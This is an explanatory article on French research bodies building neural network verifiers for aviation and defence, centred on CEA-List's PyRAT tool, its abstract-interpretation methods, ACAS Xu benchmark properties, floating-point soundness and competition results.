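# French research institutes building neural network verifiers for aerospace and defence

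## What a neural network verifier proves, and who builds them in France

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. Several French public research bodies build or apply them because the industries they work with, including aviation and defence, want to use neural networks in systems where a wrong output can kill people. Much of the work comes from CEA-List, a digital technology institute near Paris, and the Toulouse teams of ONERA, the state aerospace research centre.

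A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and passes them through a simple non-linear function, very often ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so an engineer cannot check them by reading the code. The engineer can instead run the network on many inputs and look at the outputs.

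Testing covers only a sample of inputs, but a function on board an aircraft has to behave correctly over a whole range of them. Earlier certification work on an airborne collision avoidance system had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, a Stanford paper that presented one of the first verifiers able to handle networks of practical size, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that such simulation cannot suffice for a neural network. The network's inputs are continuous, so a faulty region can lie between the sampled points, whereas an engineer can check every entry in a finite lookup table.

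### Safety properties and local robustness

A verifier needs the requirement in mathematical form. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, the paper on CEA-List's own verifier, define a safety property by two sets: a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. Write N(X) for the set of all outputs that the network produces from inputs in X. The property holds exactly when

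N(X) ⊆ Y.

A single x in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and it settles the matter the other way.

This works well when the inputs are physical quantities such as distance and speed, because an engineer can then say what X and Y ought to be. It works badly for cameras. Nobody knows how to write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, so for image networks the usual substitute is local robustness. Take one image x₀ and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if

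for every x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, arg maxᵢ N(x′)ᵢ = arg maxᵢ N(x₀)ᵢ.

In words, the highest-scoring class stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. This is also a safety property, where X is the box around x₀ and Y is the set of outputs in which that class scores highest. The guarantee is rather modest. It can hold around an image that the network misclassifies, and it covers nothing outside the box, so the same pedestrian seen from another angle needs a new proof.

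### Why verifiers compute a larger set

N(X) is hard to compute because of the ReLUs. Fixing the sign of each ReLU's input makes the whole network linear, and standard optimisation software can then settle the question. But k ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs, which is a 91-digit number for a small network with 300 ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues showed that no method is likely to remove this obstacle altogether, because deciding whether some input in X leads to an output in a given set is NP-complete. This means that a proposed input is quick to check, but finding one is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. For each clause of the formula, a small group of neurons outputs 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, and a last neuron adds up the results. If the formula has n clauses, the sum can reach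 n only when some assignment makes all of them true, so a verifier that was fast on all networks could also solve all such formulas quickly.

*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) found flaws in the early proofs and repaired them without changing the conclusion. The problem remains hard for simpler networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proved this for networks with a single layer, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proved it for networks only four neurons wide. Quantised networks, which store their numbers as small integers to fit embedded hardware, may be even harder to verify. According to the review of earlier results in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), verifying properties of these networks stated at the level of bits is PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem in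 a class that includes all of NP.

These are worst cases, and real problems are often easier. The Reluplex solver assumes a state for one ReLU at a time and backtracks on a contradiction, and it often had to do this for only about 10% of the ReLUs before the rest followed. Still, the computation that exact methods need grows quickly.

PyRAT and many other verifiers therefore compute a larger set, S, instead of the exact one. They build S from simple shapes such as boxes, and it is certain to contain N(X). If S lies inside Y, then so does N(X), which completes the proof. If part of S lies outside Y, that part may contain real outputs or only points added by the approximation. PyRAT then returns "unknown", unless a separate search finds a concrete counterexample.

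A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved (the PyRAT papers call this "correct"). Even a tool that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given unlimited time, it always determines whether the property holds. Over-approximation alone makes a verifier sound but not complete. To regain completeness on ReLU networks, PyRAT splits an undecided problem into smaller ones and analyses each.

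A verifier's implementation may be unsound even if its method has been proved sound. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete for exact arithmetic, but implemented it with floating-point numbers for speed. They added checks on the accumulated rounding error, and acknowledged that these checks increase confidence but don't guarantee soundness.

### ACAS Xu and its first property

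The recurring example in this work is ACAS Xu, the drone version of a new family of airborne collision avoidance systems. Five quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: its distance ρ, its angle θ from the drone's heading, its heading ψ relative to the drone's, the drone's speed v_own and the intruder's speed v_int. The system also uses the time left until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory. The horizontal logic outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second). The designers computed a score, the expected cost, for every advisory at every point of a grid of situations and stored the scores in lookup tables. In flight, the system finds the nearest grid point and selects the advisory with the lowest score.

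Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, count five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each covers nearly 90 million situations and takes up 944 megabytes. Current avionics cannot hold that much, so *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) proposed neural networks that approximate the scores. The set now commonly used has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation. Each network takes the five quantities as inputs, returns five scores, and has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

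How closely the networks match the tables depends on the measure. In the 2018 paper's simulations, the compressed system performed as well as the original table. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables point by point. They found agreement of between 92% and 99% where the table prescribes "clear of conflict", but only between 57% and 70% where it prescribes a turn. The two results are compatible, because a drone that turns weakly where the table prefers a strong turn may well still miss the intruder. But the gap means that confidence in the tables doesn't automatically extend to the networks, so certification requires establishing what the networks themselves do.

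Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for this purpose, and these became a standard benchmark. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone:

- ρ ≥ 55,947.691 feet (about 17 kilometres)
- v_own ≥ 1,145 feet per second (about 349 metres per second)
- v_int ≤ 60 feet per second (about 18 metres per second)
- required: the score for clear of conflict is at most 1,500

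The score has no physical unit, and lower is better. Both angles can take any value, so X is a five-dimensional box that covers intruders in every direction, and Y is the set of outputs whose clear-of-conflict score is at most 1,500. Reluplex proved the property on 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The successful proofs took a total of about 110 hours and 1.5 million case splits.

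Proving that the clear-of-conflict score stays below 1,500 does not prove that the network will choose that advisory, because another may score lower. Property 2 covers the same inputs and requires only that clear of conflict never be the worst of the five options. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The verifier's results were correct, but the requirement itself was doubtful. Katz and colleagues later judged these failures acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory.

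When vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, property 8 allows only "clear of conflict" or another weak left. Reluplex found an input on which the network breaks this rule. When Boniol and colleagues later checked the original table for the same previous advisory, it obeyed the rule at every grid point. Verifiers are meant to find network faults like this one, which the table's entries do not show.

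Verifiers usually read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file. Both formats are standard, which makes it easy to run many tools on the same problems. But CEA-List's researchers consider the usual test sets biased towards a very specific class of tasks, far from what industrial users need, according to the institute's research page *Verification of neural networks*. They also see a wide gap between what an engineer can specify formally and what current tools can take as input.

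### The French institutes

CEA-List is the French institute that builds a general-purpose verifier. Its engineers have developed PyRAT since 2019, alongside CAISAR, a platform that passes one specification to several verifiers. CEA-List belongs to the CEA, the French atomic and alternative energies commission, which dates from 1945. The CEA is a public industrial and commercial establishment, and Hcéres (2025), the state's research evaluation agency, lists its supervising ministers as those for energy, research, industry and defence. According to the profile the CEA supplied to AJSPI, the French association of science journalists, its remit covers defence and security, energy, technological research for industry, and fundamental research. CEA-List falls under the third, with a mission to develop digital technology and transfer it to companies. CEA-List has about 1,000 people, including 160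 doctoral students, and an annual budget of €137 million, 80% of it from external sources, according to its *Rapport scientifique 2025* (2026).

Inria, the national institute for digital science, is a public research body with a broader and more academic remit. It runs the state's programme agency for digital technology and, with the CEA and the research organisation CNRS, leads the €73 million national research programme on the foundations of AI. Inria researcher Caterina Urban developed Libra, which uses some of the same mathematics as PyRAT but checks networks for fairness rather than the safety properties that matter on an aircraft.

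A law of 3 May 1946 created ONERA to revive French aeronautical research after the war, according to Theatrum Belli's *ONERA 80 années d'excellence au service de notre souveraineté militaire* (2026). Its mission is to develop, orient, coordinate and promote aerospace research, and it answers to the armed forces ministry. ONERA's *Rapport annuel* (2025) puts the 2024 budget at €336 million, with 38% from state subsidy and the rest from its own income, mainly contracts. It has 2,207 staff and 377 doctoral students.

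ONERA mainly applies and assesses neural network verifiers. It also looks for ways to avoid needing them. In a joint study with the aerospace school ISAE-SUPAERO, Boniol and colleagues store the decisions of each ACAS Xu table exactly, in under 3 megabytes, without a neural network. Their method loses the scores themselves, which the system needs when it faces several intruders at once.

The technological research institutes Saint Exupéry, in Toulouse, and SystemX, at Paris-Saclay, are foundations where public laboratories and companies do joint research and share the cost with the state. In this field, they mostly contribute industrial problems and test tools on them. Saint Exupéry, for instance, worked with the software company CS Group and Toulouse researchers on a camera system that detects and tracks intruding drones.

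Those researchers belonged to ANITI, the Toulouse AI institute, which the state supports as part of its national AI strategy. ANITI organises its research in chairs shared between laboratories and companies. Its *CertifAI* (2023), which presents the chair on certification, lists members from ONERA, two Toulouse computer science laboratories, Airbus and CS Group, along with four doctoral students. The chair aims to create a development process for machine learning systems that supplies some of the evidence a certification authority will ask for, and verification is one step in that process. ANITI, too, mainly applies and assesses verifiers. The chair presents only one, DecoMon, as the work of a member, Mélanie Ducoffe of Airbus. Airbus publishes DecoMon as open-source software and uses it in its business units.

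## How PyRAT computes its proofs

PyRAT (Python Reachability Assessment Tool) takes a network and a property, and returns True, False, Unknown or Timeout. It simplifies the network, looks for counterexamples and passes shapes, which represent sets of possible values, through the layers. If the shapes are too large to determine whether the property holds, PyRAT can split the problem and analyse the parts.

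PyRAT uses abstract interpretation, a method Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for ordinary programs. The method computes with simple shapes that contain all the values a program can produce, rather than with each value separately. A family of such shapes, such as all boxes, is called an abstract domain. For every type of layer, the domain needs a rule that turns any shape containing the layer's possible inputs into one containing its possible outputs. PyRAT starts with a shape that contains X and applies the rules layer by layer, so the final shape is certain to contain N(X).

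Neural networks are in one way easier to analyse this way than ordinary software because, as Lemesle and colleagues point out, they have no loops and allocate no memory. They consist of linear and non-linear operations on very large matrices. The difficulty is precision, because at a non-linear layer the analysis may include values that no real input produces, and later layers can magnify this error.

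### Reading and simplifying the problem

PyRAT mainly takes models in ONNX format, with more limited support for Keras, TensorFlow and PyTorch, and translates them all into its own internal representation. The user can specify the property in a VNN-LIB file, a short text file or a few lines of Python. In the simplest case, the property consists of an interval for each input and a condition on the outputs, which can combine comparisons with "and", "or" and "not".

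In PyRAT's own format, the user writes what should be true of the outputs, for example y₀ ≥ 3. In VNN-COMP, the yearly international competition of neural network verifiers, a VNN-LIB file instead describes a counterexample, and a verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits the description (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The 2026 competition introduced VNN-LIB 2.0, which has a formal grammar and can express properties that involve several networks.

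PyRAT then rewrites the network to make it easier to analyse, without changing anything that matters for the property. It removes redundant transpositions and merges a matrix multiplication with the addition that follows it. It also removes a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities, if the property doesn't need it. For example, a final softmax doesn't affect which class scores highest, because it keeps the scores in the same order.

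Max pooling, a common layer in image networks, needs more work. It keeps the largest value in each small patch, and verifiers handle it less well than they handle ReLUs. An earlier tool, DNNV, therefore built the maximum out of ReLUs:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

PyRAT uses a shorter version:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b.

The two formulas are equal because ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) = b. But an approximate analysis treats each ReLU separately, so when b can be either positive or negative, it has to approximate two more ReLUs for the longer formula than for the shorter one, which uses b directly.

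### Boxes

The cheapest domain is the box, which keeps one interval for every value in the network. The rules are those of interval arithmetic:

- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- λ[a, b] = [λa, λb] if λ ≥ 0, and [λb, λa] if λ < 0
- ReLU([a, b]) = [max(0, a), max(0, b)]

To compute the lower bound of a weighted sum, PyRAT multiplies each positive weight by the lower end of its input's interval and each negative weight by the upper end. It does the reverse for the upper bound. PyRAT handles a whole layer at once by splitting its weight matrix into positive and negative parts. The analysis takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network once, because it computes two bounds for each value the network computes.

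Boxes are often imprecise because they hold no information about how two values depend on each other. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives x − x the range [−2, 2], although the result is always 0. The same thing happens in a tiny network that computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1].

For x in [−1, 1], y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, so y ranges over [0, 1]. Boxes give [0, 1] for each ReLU and therefore [0, 2] for the sum, but y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

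The error also builds up from layer to layer. *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability* (Durand, 2025), a doctoral thesis prepared at CEA-List and Inria, illustrates this with a square that rotates 45 degrees at each step. A box's sides must stay parallel to the axes, so the smallest box around the rotated square has twice its area. After eight steps the square is back in its original position, but the computed box has 256 times the square's area.

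### Zonotopes

A zonotope avoids this by writing every value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, each of which can be anything between −1 and 1:

xᵢ = βᵢ + Σⱼ αᵢⱼ εⱼ.

PyRAT converts the input box by writing each input between l and u as (u + l)/2 + ((u − l)/2)·ε, with a separate symbol ε for each input. In ACAS Xu property 1, for example, the intruder's speed lies between 0 and 60 feet per second, so it becomes 30 + 30ε. To convert back to an interval, PyRAT takes the centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute weights, Σⱼ |αᵢⱼ|.

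Values that depend on each other share symbols, so if x is ε₁, then x − x is ε₁ − ε₁, which is 0. Linear layers add no error, because adding two zonotopes adds their centres and weights, and multiplying a zonotope by a constant scales its centre and weights. A zonotope can therefore represent the turning square exactly.

Error enters at the ReLUs. Suppose a ReLU's input x lies between l and u. If l is positive, the output is x. If u is negative, the output is 0. Both cases are exact. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and no single straight line describes it. PyRAT then replaces the bent graph with a strip between two parallel lines:

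y = a·x + b/2 + (b/2)·ε_new, where a = u/(u − l) and b = −u·l/(u − l).

The strip's lower edge is the line a·x, and its upper edge is the line a·x + b, which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The new noise symbol covers the space between them.

Durand notes that any slope λ between 0 and 1 would be sound. Choosing λ = u/(u − l) makes the strip between the two lines as thin as possible. The lower line touches the graph at the bend, and the upper line must lie on or above the graph at both ends of the interval. The graph is −λ·l above the lower line at l and (1 − λ)·u above it at u. The larger of these heights sets the thickness of the strip, and it is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at λ = u/(u − l).

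In the example, x is ε₁, l is −1 and u is 1, so a and b are both 1/2. The rule gives

- ReLU(x): 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂
- ReLU(−x): 0.25 − 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₃

and their sum is 0.5 + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃. The ε₁ terms have cancelled, and the range is exactly [0, 1].

Boxes can still give tighter bounds than zonotopes. Taken alone, the zonotope expression for ReLU(x) can fall to −0.5, which ReLU never outputs, whereas the box gives the correct range, [0, 1]. PyRAT therefore runs the box domain alongside the others by default and keeps the intersection of their results, which adds little computation.

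PyRAT encloses smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, in a similar strip. The strip's edges have the same slope as the line between the two ends of the curve, and they pass through the points where the curve lies furthest above and below that line. Because no section of a sigmoid is exactly straight, PyRAT always adds a noise symbol for it, even where a ReLU would be stable.

PyRAT also has its own version of DeepPoly, a domain from ETH Zurich that bounds each value from above and below with separate linear expressions. For an unstable ReLU, the upper line again joins the two ends of the graph, but the lower line has a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. No domain is always the most precise. *CAISAR* (2022), which presented CEA-List's specification platform, already listed PyRAT's three main domains as zonotopes, DeepPoly and an interval domain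 that keeps some symbolic relations.

### Comparing two outputs

Many properties compare outputs. Local robustness, for instance, requires one class to score higher than all the others. Converting each output to an interval first would throw away the relations that the zonotope has kept. Lemesle and colleagues give an example where the property is y₀ ≤ y₁ and the analysis ends with

- y₀ = 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2
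- y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁

As intervals, y₀ and y₁ are [−7, 3] and [−3, 3]. These overlap, so the intervals alone can't prove the property. But the difference y₀ − y₁ is 2ε₀ − 2, which lies in [−4, 0], so y₀ never exceeds y₁ and the property holds.

PyRAT gets this benefit automatically by adding a linear layer to the end of the network. The layer computes the differences that the property needs, and PyRAT restates the property in terms of them. Because the layer is linear, it introduces no approximation of its own.

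### Merging noise symbols

The computation needed for operations on a zonotope with d values and m symbols grows at least in proportion to m × d. Each unstable ReLU adds a symbol, so an ACAS Xu network can end up with 305 symbols, five for the inputs and 300 for the ReLUs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels needs 150,528 symbols before the first layer if every pixel value can vary.

PyRAT can cap the number of symbols by merging some of them. The merged version must cover everything the originals covered, so the result stays sound but gets larger, and some relations between values are lost. For example, if two outputs share the term 0.1ε₇, the term cancels when PyRAT subtracts one output from the other. It no longer cancels if a merger has given each output its own symbol. Which symbols to merge and how many to keep depends on the network, and PyRAT has several settings that let the user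 control this.

### Constrained zonotopes

Part of the strip around an unstable ReLU is plainly impossible. A ReLU's output is never below 0 and never below its input, yet the strip includes such points. A constrained zonotope removes them by adding linear inequalities on the noise symbols:

Σⱼ Aₖⱼ εⱼ + bₖ ≥ 0 for each constraint k.

For every unstable ReLU, PyRAT adds the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x. They reduce the strip to a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph.

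Finding the range of a value now takes more work. Without constraints, PyRAT could simply add up absolute weights. With them, the lower bound is the solution of an optimisation problem: minimise β + Σⱼ αⱼεⱼ over all the noise values that satisfy the constraints. Standard solvers can do this, but they scale badly as constraints accumulate. They are also often unsound, because they don't control their own rounding errors. PyRAT solves the dual problem instead. It gives each constraint a multiplier λₖ ≥ 0 and computes

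L(λ) = β − Σₖ λₖbₖ − Σⱼ |αⱼ − Σₖ λₖAₖⱼ|.

Every choice of non-negative multipliers gives a valid lower bound. When the noise values satisfy the constraints, each constraint expression is zero or positive, so subtracting λₖ times that expression from the value cannot increase it. L(λ) is the minimum of this reduced expression over all noise values between −1 and 1, including those that break the constraints. Including these extra values cannot raise the minimum, so L(λ) never exceeds the true minimum.

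For example, z = ReLU(x) − x ranges over [0, 1] when x is in [−1, 1]. Boxes give [−1, 2], and the zonotope 0.25 − 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ gives [−0.5, 1]. Because the ReLU's output is at least its input, the zonotope expression can be constrained to be at least 0. A multiplier of 0 ignores this constraint and leaves the lower bound at −0.5. A multiplier of 0.5 raises the bound to −0.25, and a multiplier of 1 raises it to 0, which is exact. A multiplier of 2 gives −1, which is looser than ignoring the constraint but still correct.

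PyRAT looks for good multipliers with gradient ascent, the same kind of method that people use to train networks. The result is valid wherever the search stops, so a badly tuned or interrupted optimisation makes the bound less precise but can't produce a false proof.

### Hybrid zonotopes

Even the triangle contains points that aren't on the ReLU's graph. A hybrid zonotope can exclude all of them. Besides the ordinary noise symbols, it has binary ones, which can only be −1 or 1. Each combination of binary values selects one constrained zonotope, so a hybrid zonotope with m binary symbols is a union of up to 2ᵐ constrained zonotopes. One binary symbol is enough to describe both straight pieces of a ReLU, so a hybrid zonotope can represent a whole ReLU network exactly.

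The description stays compact. A layer of d ReLUs adds 4d ordinary symbols, d binary symbols and 3d constraints, so the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network would add 1,200 ordinary symbols, 300 binary symbols and 900 constraints. The user can build the description once and reuse it for several input sets.

Computing the range of an output is the hard step for PyRAT. Because some symbols can take only two values, this is a mixed-integer linear programming problem, and in the worst case the number of combinations a solver has to check doubles with every binary symbol. The hybrid zonotope leaves the solver with the problem that Katz and colleagues proved NP-complete. In Lemesle and colleagues' tests, the method worked very well on a network with 75 neurons and badly on ACAS Xu.

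### Counterexamples and the four answers

Before it computes any shapes, PyRAT searches for counterexamples. It tries random points in X and runs adversarial attacks, which typically follow the network's gradients towards an output that would break the property. It runs the original network on each candidate. If one breaks the property, PyRAT returns it with the answer False and stops.

PyRAT also returns False when the whole output shape lies outside Y. Every input in the box then breaks the property, so PyRAT uses one of them as the counterexample. It returns True when the output shape lies entirely inside Y, and Unknown when the shape lies only partly inside, unless the user has turned on splitting. It returns Timeout when the analysis hits the time limit before reaching a result.

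Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but two programs may compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Close to the edge of Y, that difference can decide whether the counterexample holds. VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that one verifier could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers compute the output with a fixed version of the standard ONNX software. If this output satisfies the counterexample's conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its result can't count as evidence against a tool that proved the property.

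### Splitting the inputs

When the answer is Unknown, PyRAT can split the problem and analyse the parts, a technique called branch and bound. The most direct way is to divide the input box.

Splitting x at 0 lets the box domain find the exact output range of the earlier tiny network, which previously required a zonotope. On [−1, 0], the box domain gives 0 for ReLU(x) and [0, 1] for ReLU(−x). On [0, 1], it gives [0, 1] for ReLU(x) and 0 for ReLU(−x). The sum therefore lies in [0, 1] on both halves.

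Usually one cut isn't enough. Durand gives a network with two inputs for which interval arithmetic yields [0, 22]. After one cut the two halves together give [2, 20], while the true range is [6, 16]. PyRAT therefore works through a list:

1. Take an input box from the list and analyse it.
2. If the answer is False, stop, because a counterexample in one part is also a counterexample for the whole.
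3. If the answer is Unknown, choose one input, cut its interval into equal parts and put the new boxes on the list.
4. If the list is empty, answer True.

The number of boxes depends heavily on which input PyRAT cuts. An obvious choice is the input with the widest interval, but a wide input may hardly affect the output. PyRAT uses a score that Durand developed with colleagues at CEA-List and Inria and published in *ReCIPH* (2022). The name stands for Relational Coefficients for Input Partitioning Heuristic. At the end of an analysis with a domain such as DeepPoly, PyRAT already has a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the output, both written in terms of the inputs. If input i has the coefficient pᵢ in the lower bound and qᵢ in the upper bound, its score is

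ρᵢ = (uᵢ − lᵢ) · |pᵢ + qᵢ| / 2.

PyRAT scores each input by multiplying the width of its interval by its average influence on the output, then cuts the input with the highest score. Suppose one input has width 4 and influence coefficients 0.4 and 0.6, and another has width 1 and coefficients 2.5 and 3.5. Their scores are 2 and 3, so PyRAT cuts the narrower one.

When a property contains several comparisons that must all hold, PyRAT averages the scores across them. If only one must hold, PyRAT uses the comparison that is closest to holding. These rules assume that the property is true. A user who expects it to be false can swap them, because one failed comparison refutes an "and", while every comparison must fail to refute an "or".

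The score takes almost no extra computation, since the analysis has already produced the coefficients. An older heuristic estimates each input's influence from the network's gradients, which requires an extra backward pass. On one ACAS Xu problem, Durand found that computing these gradients took more than three quarters of the total time. Using the score instead of cutting the widest input can greatly reduce the number of analyses, which fell from about 319,000 to about 16,000 for ACAS Xu property 3. On property 10, however, the gradient heuristic needed fewer cuts than the score. According to Durand, the leading American verifier, α,β-CROWN, has used a heuristic similar to the score since September 2022.

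Cutting the inputs can bring the computed range as close to the true one as the user likes, but PyRAT may still never prove a property that holds with no margin. This convergence also requires that a smaller input box never produces an output shape that extends outside the larger box's. DeepPoly doesn't guarantee this, although Durand reports that repeated cuts work well with it in practice.

The number of inputs is a more serious limit. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs once gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels would give 2³⁰⁷². Cutting only a few of those inputs achieves little, because the inputs of an image network usually act together. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, propose cuts along any flat surface through the input space, so that one cut can involve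 many inputs.

### Splitting the ReLUs

Cutting at a ReLU also affects many inputs at once. PyRAT picks an unstable ReLU and analyses the network twice, once assuming the ReLU's input is negative and once assuming it is positive. The ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no strip or new noise symbol.

PyRAT must also use the assumption, or it would analyse the whole input box in both cases. With constrained zonotopes this is simple, because the assumption becomes one more linear constraint on the noise symbols. In the tiny network, assuming that the input of ReLU(x) is negative means x ≤ 0. This also fixes the other ReLU and gives the same result as cutting the input at 0.

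If PyRAT keeps splitting on unstable ReLUs, every ReLU in a subproblem is eventually fixed. The network is then linear on that subproblem, and the constrained zonotope can represent it exactly. This is why Lemesle and colleagues call PyRAT complete for ReLU networks, although k unstable ReLUs may lead to 2ᵏ subproblems.

The choice of which ReLU to split matters a lot, as it does with inputs. PyRAT scores each unstable ReLU by multiplying two estimates: how much the ReLU's behaviour changes when PyRAT fixes its sign, and how strongly the ReLU influences the output. With zonotopes, the second estimate comes from the weight, at the output, of the noise symbol that the ReLU introduced. The score is quick to compute, but it ignores that fixing one ReLU can fix others in later layers and that the new constraint can tighten the bounds on ReLUs elsewhere. Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge both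 omissions and plan to improve the estimate.

Which kind of splitting works better depends mostly on how many inputs and unstable ReLUs the network has. ACAS Xu has five inputs and up to 300 unstable ReLUs, so PyRAT does better by splitting the inputs. An image network has too many inputs for this, so PyRAT splits the ReLUs. ReLU splitting is the newer method in PyRAT. The team's entry in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) mentions only GPU computation and a local counterexample search for larger networks. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the team lists ReLU splitting on a GPU and claims completeness.

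### Rounding errors

All of this assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers as floating-point values with limited precision. A rounding error could shrink a shape slightly, so that it no longer contains every real output. For each number x it computes, PyRAT therefore keeps two floating-point numbers, one at or below x and one at or above it. The computed shape then contains the true one despite rounding.

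PyRAT's protection against rounding errors works only on an ordinary processor (CPU), and users can switch it off to save time. PyRAT does its arithmetic in one of two standard Python libraries, NumPy or PyTorch. NumPy is faster on small networks, while PyTorch can run large ones on a graphics processor (GPU). But PyRAT can't control the direction of rounding on a GPU, so Lemesle and colleagues state that GPU runs lose soundness with respect to real arithmetic. The team's 2023 competition entry includes the same restriction. The 2025 entry omits it from a paragraph that covers both floating-point soundness and fast GPU computation, which could mislead readers.

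Losing the guarantee against rounding errors on a GPU affects the networks that are hardest to verify, because large image networks need a GPU for verification to finish in reasonable time. In 2026, PyRAT entered VNN-COMP on a machine with a GPU. Rounding errors are usually small, so a True result with a comfortable margin is very probably right even on a GPU. But that is weaker than a proof, and an engineer who wanted to use it as safety evidence would have to repeat the run on a CPU or justify the rounding separately.

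Even when PyRAT runs on a CPU, it proves facts about the network as a mathematical function on real numbers, while the aircraft would run a program that rounds its results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this difference matters. In double precision, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right can give 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ before adding 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same terms in a different order can therefore get different results, and a shape that contains the exact result may not contain both of theirs.

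Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the computer's arithmetic and change their behaviour in one particular environment. None of the verifiers they tested detected this. Their argument applies to any tool that, like PyRAT, guarantees bounds only on the real-number result. Engineers who trust the network's supplier need not worry about deliberate sabotage, and in an ordinary network the discrepancies will usually be tiny. But a strict proof about the installed software would have to account for how that software carries out its arithmetic. This seems more feasible for a fixed program on an aircraft computer than for a GPU, where the order of operations can change from one run to the next.

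### Quantised networks

Integers avoid much of the trouble caused by floating-point rounding, because their sums are the same in any order unless they overflow. Airbus wanted to use networks quantised to 8-bit integers for collision avoidance, and the CEA-List team extended PyRAT to handle them.

The quantized networks do most of the work in their matrix multiplications with integers, but the standard ONNX operators still rely partly on floating-point numbers, so the network has to convert between the two. Converting a floating-point number to an integer is a staircase function, whose output stays constant over a range of inputs and then jumps, so PyRAT needed a new rule to handle it.

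If the whole interval [l, u] lies on a single step, the output is one known integer and the rule is exact. For example, every number between 1.6 and 2.3 rounds to 2. If the interval covers several steps, PyRAT keeps the input's zonotope and adds a noise symbol for the rounding:

y = x + 0.5·ε_new.

Lemesle and colleagues print two conflicting versions of the rounding formula, one with the centre unchanged and one with the centre raised by 0.5. Only the unchanged centre fits rounding to the nearest integer, which never moves a number by more than a half. The raised centre would fit rounding up, where the output lies between x and x + 1.

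An input between 1.2 and 2.8 is written as 2 + 0.8ε₁. The rounding rule turns this into 2 + 0.8ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, which has range [0.7, 3.3]. The possible outputs are 1, 2 and 3. Since rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, the box domain can round the endpoints to get [1, 3]. Running both domains together helps here as well, because the box gives the tighter range and the zonotope keeps the link to ε₁ for later layers.

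The conversions weaken PyRAT's guarantee of completeness. PyRAT is complete for ReLU networks because a ReLU has only two straight pieces, and fixing the sign of its input removes the approximation. A conversion to an 8-bit integer may have up to 256 steps, and fixing the ReLUs doesn't make it linear. Dividing the input space into smaller boxes still helps, since small enough boxes will mostly lie on single steps. This is practical for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs. PyRAT also covers the rounding errors in the remaining floating-point operations, so Lemesle and colleagues describe its analysis of these networks as correct with respect to floating-point arithmetic.

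## How PyRAT has performed in tests and competitions

PyRAT settles nearly every standard property of small control networks within minutes, but at most about half of the properties in the hardest standard image tests. This holds both in CEA-List's own experiments and in VNN-COMP, a competition where other teams set the problems.

Lemesle and colleagues tested PyRAT on four sets of properties, using a single thread of a laptop processor, plus a GPU for the image network. The table shows how many properties each method proved.

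| Method | Mooring lines: 7 inputs, 4 properties | LinearizeNN: 4 inputs, 60 properties | ACAS Xu: 5 inputs, 186 properties | CIFAR-100: 3,072 inputs, 100 properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, no splitting | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes, no splitting | 0 | 10 | 42 | 8 |
| Zonotopes, splitting inputs | 4 | 58 | 133 | not reported |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting inputs | 4 | 58 | 138 | 8 |
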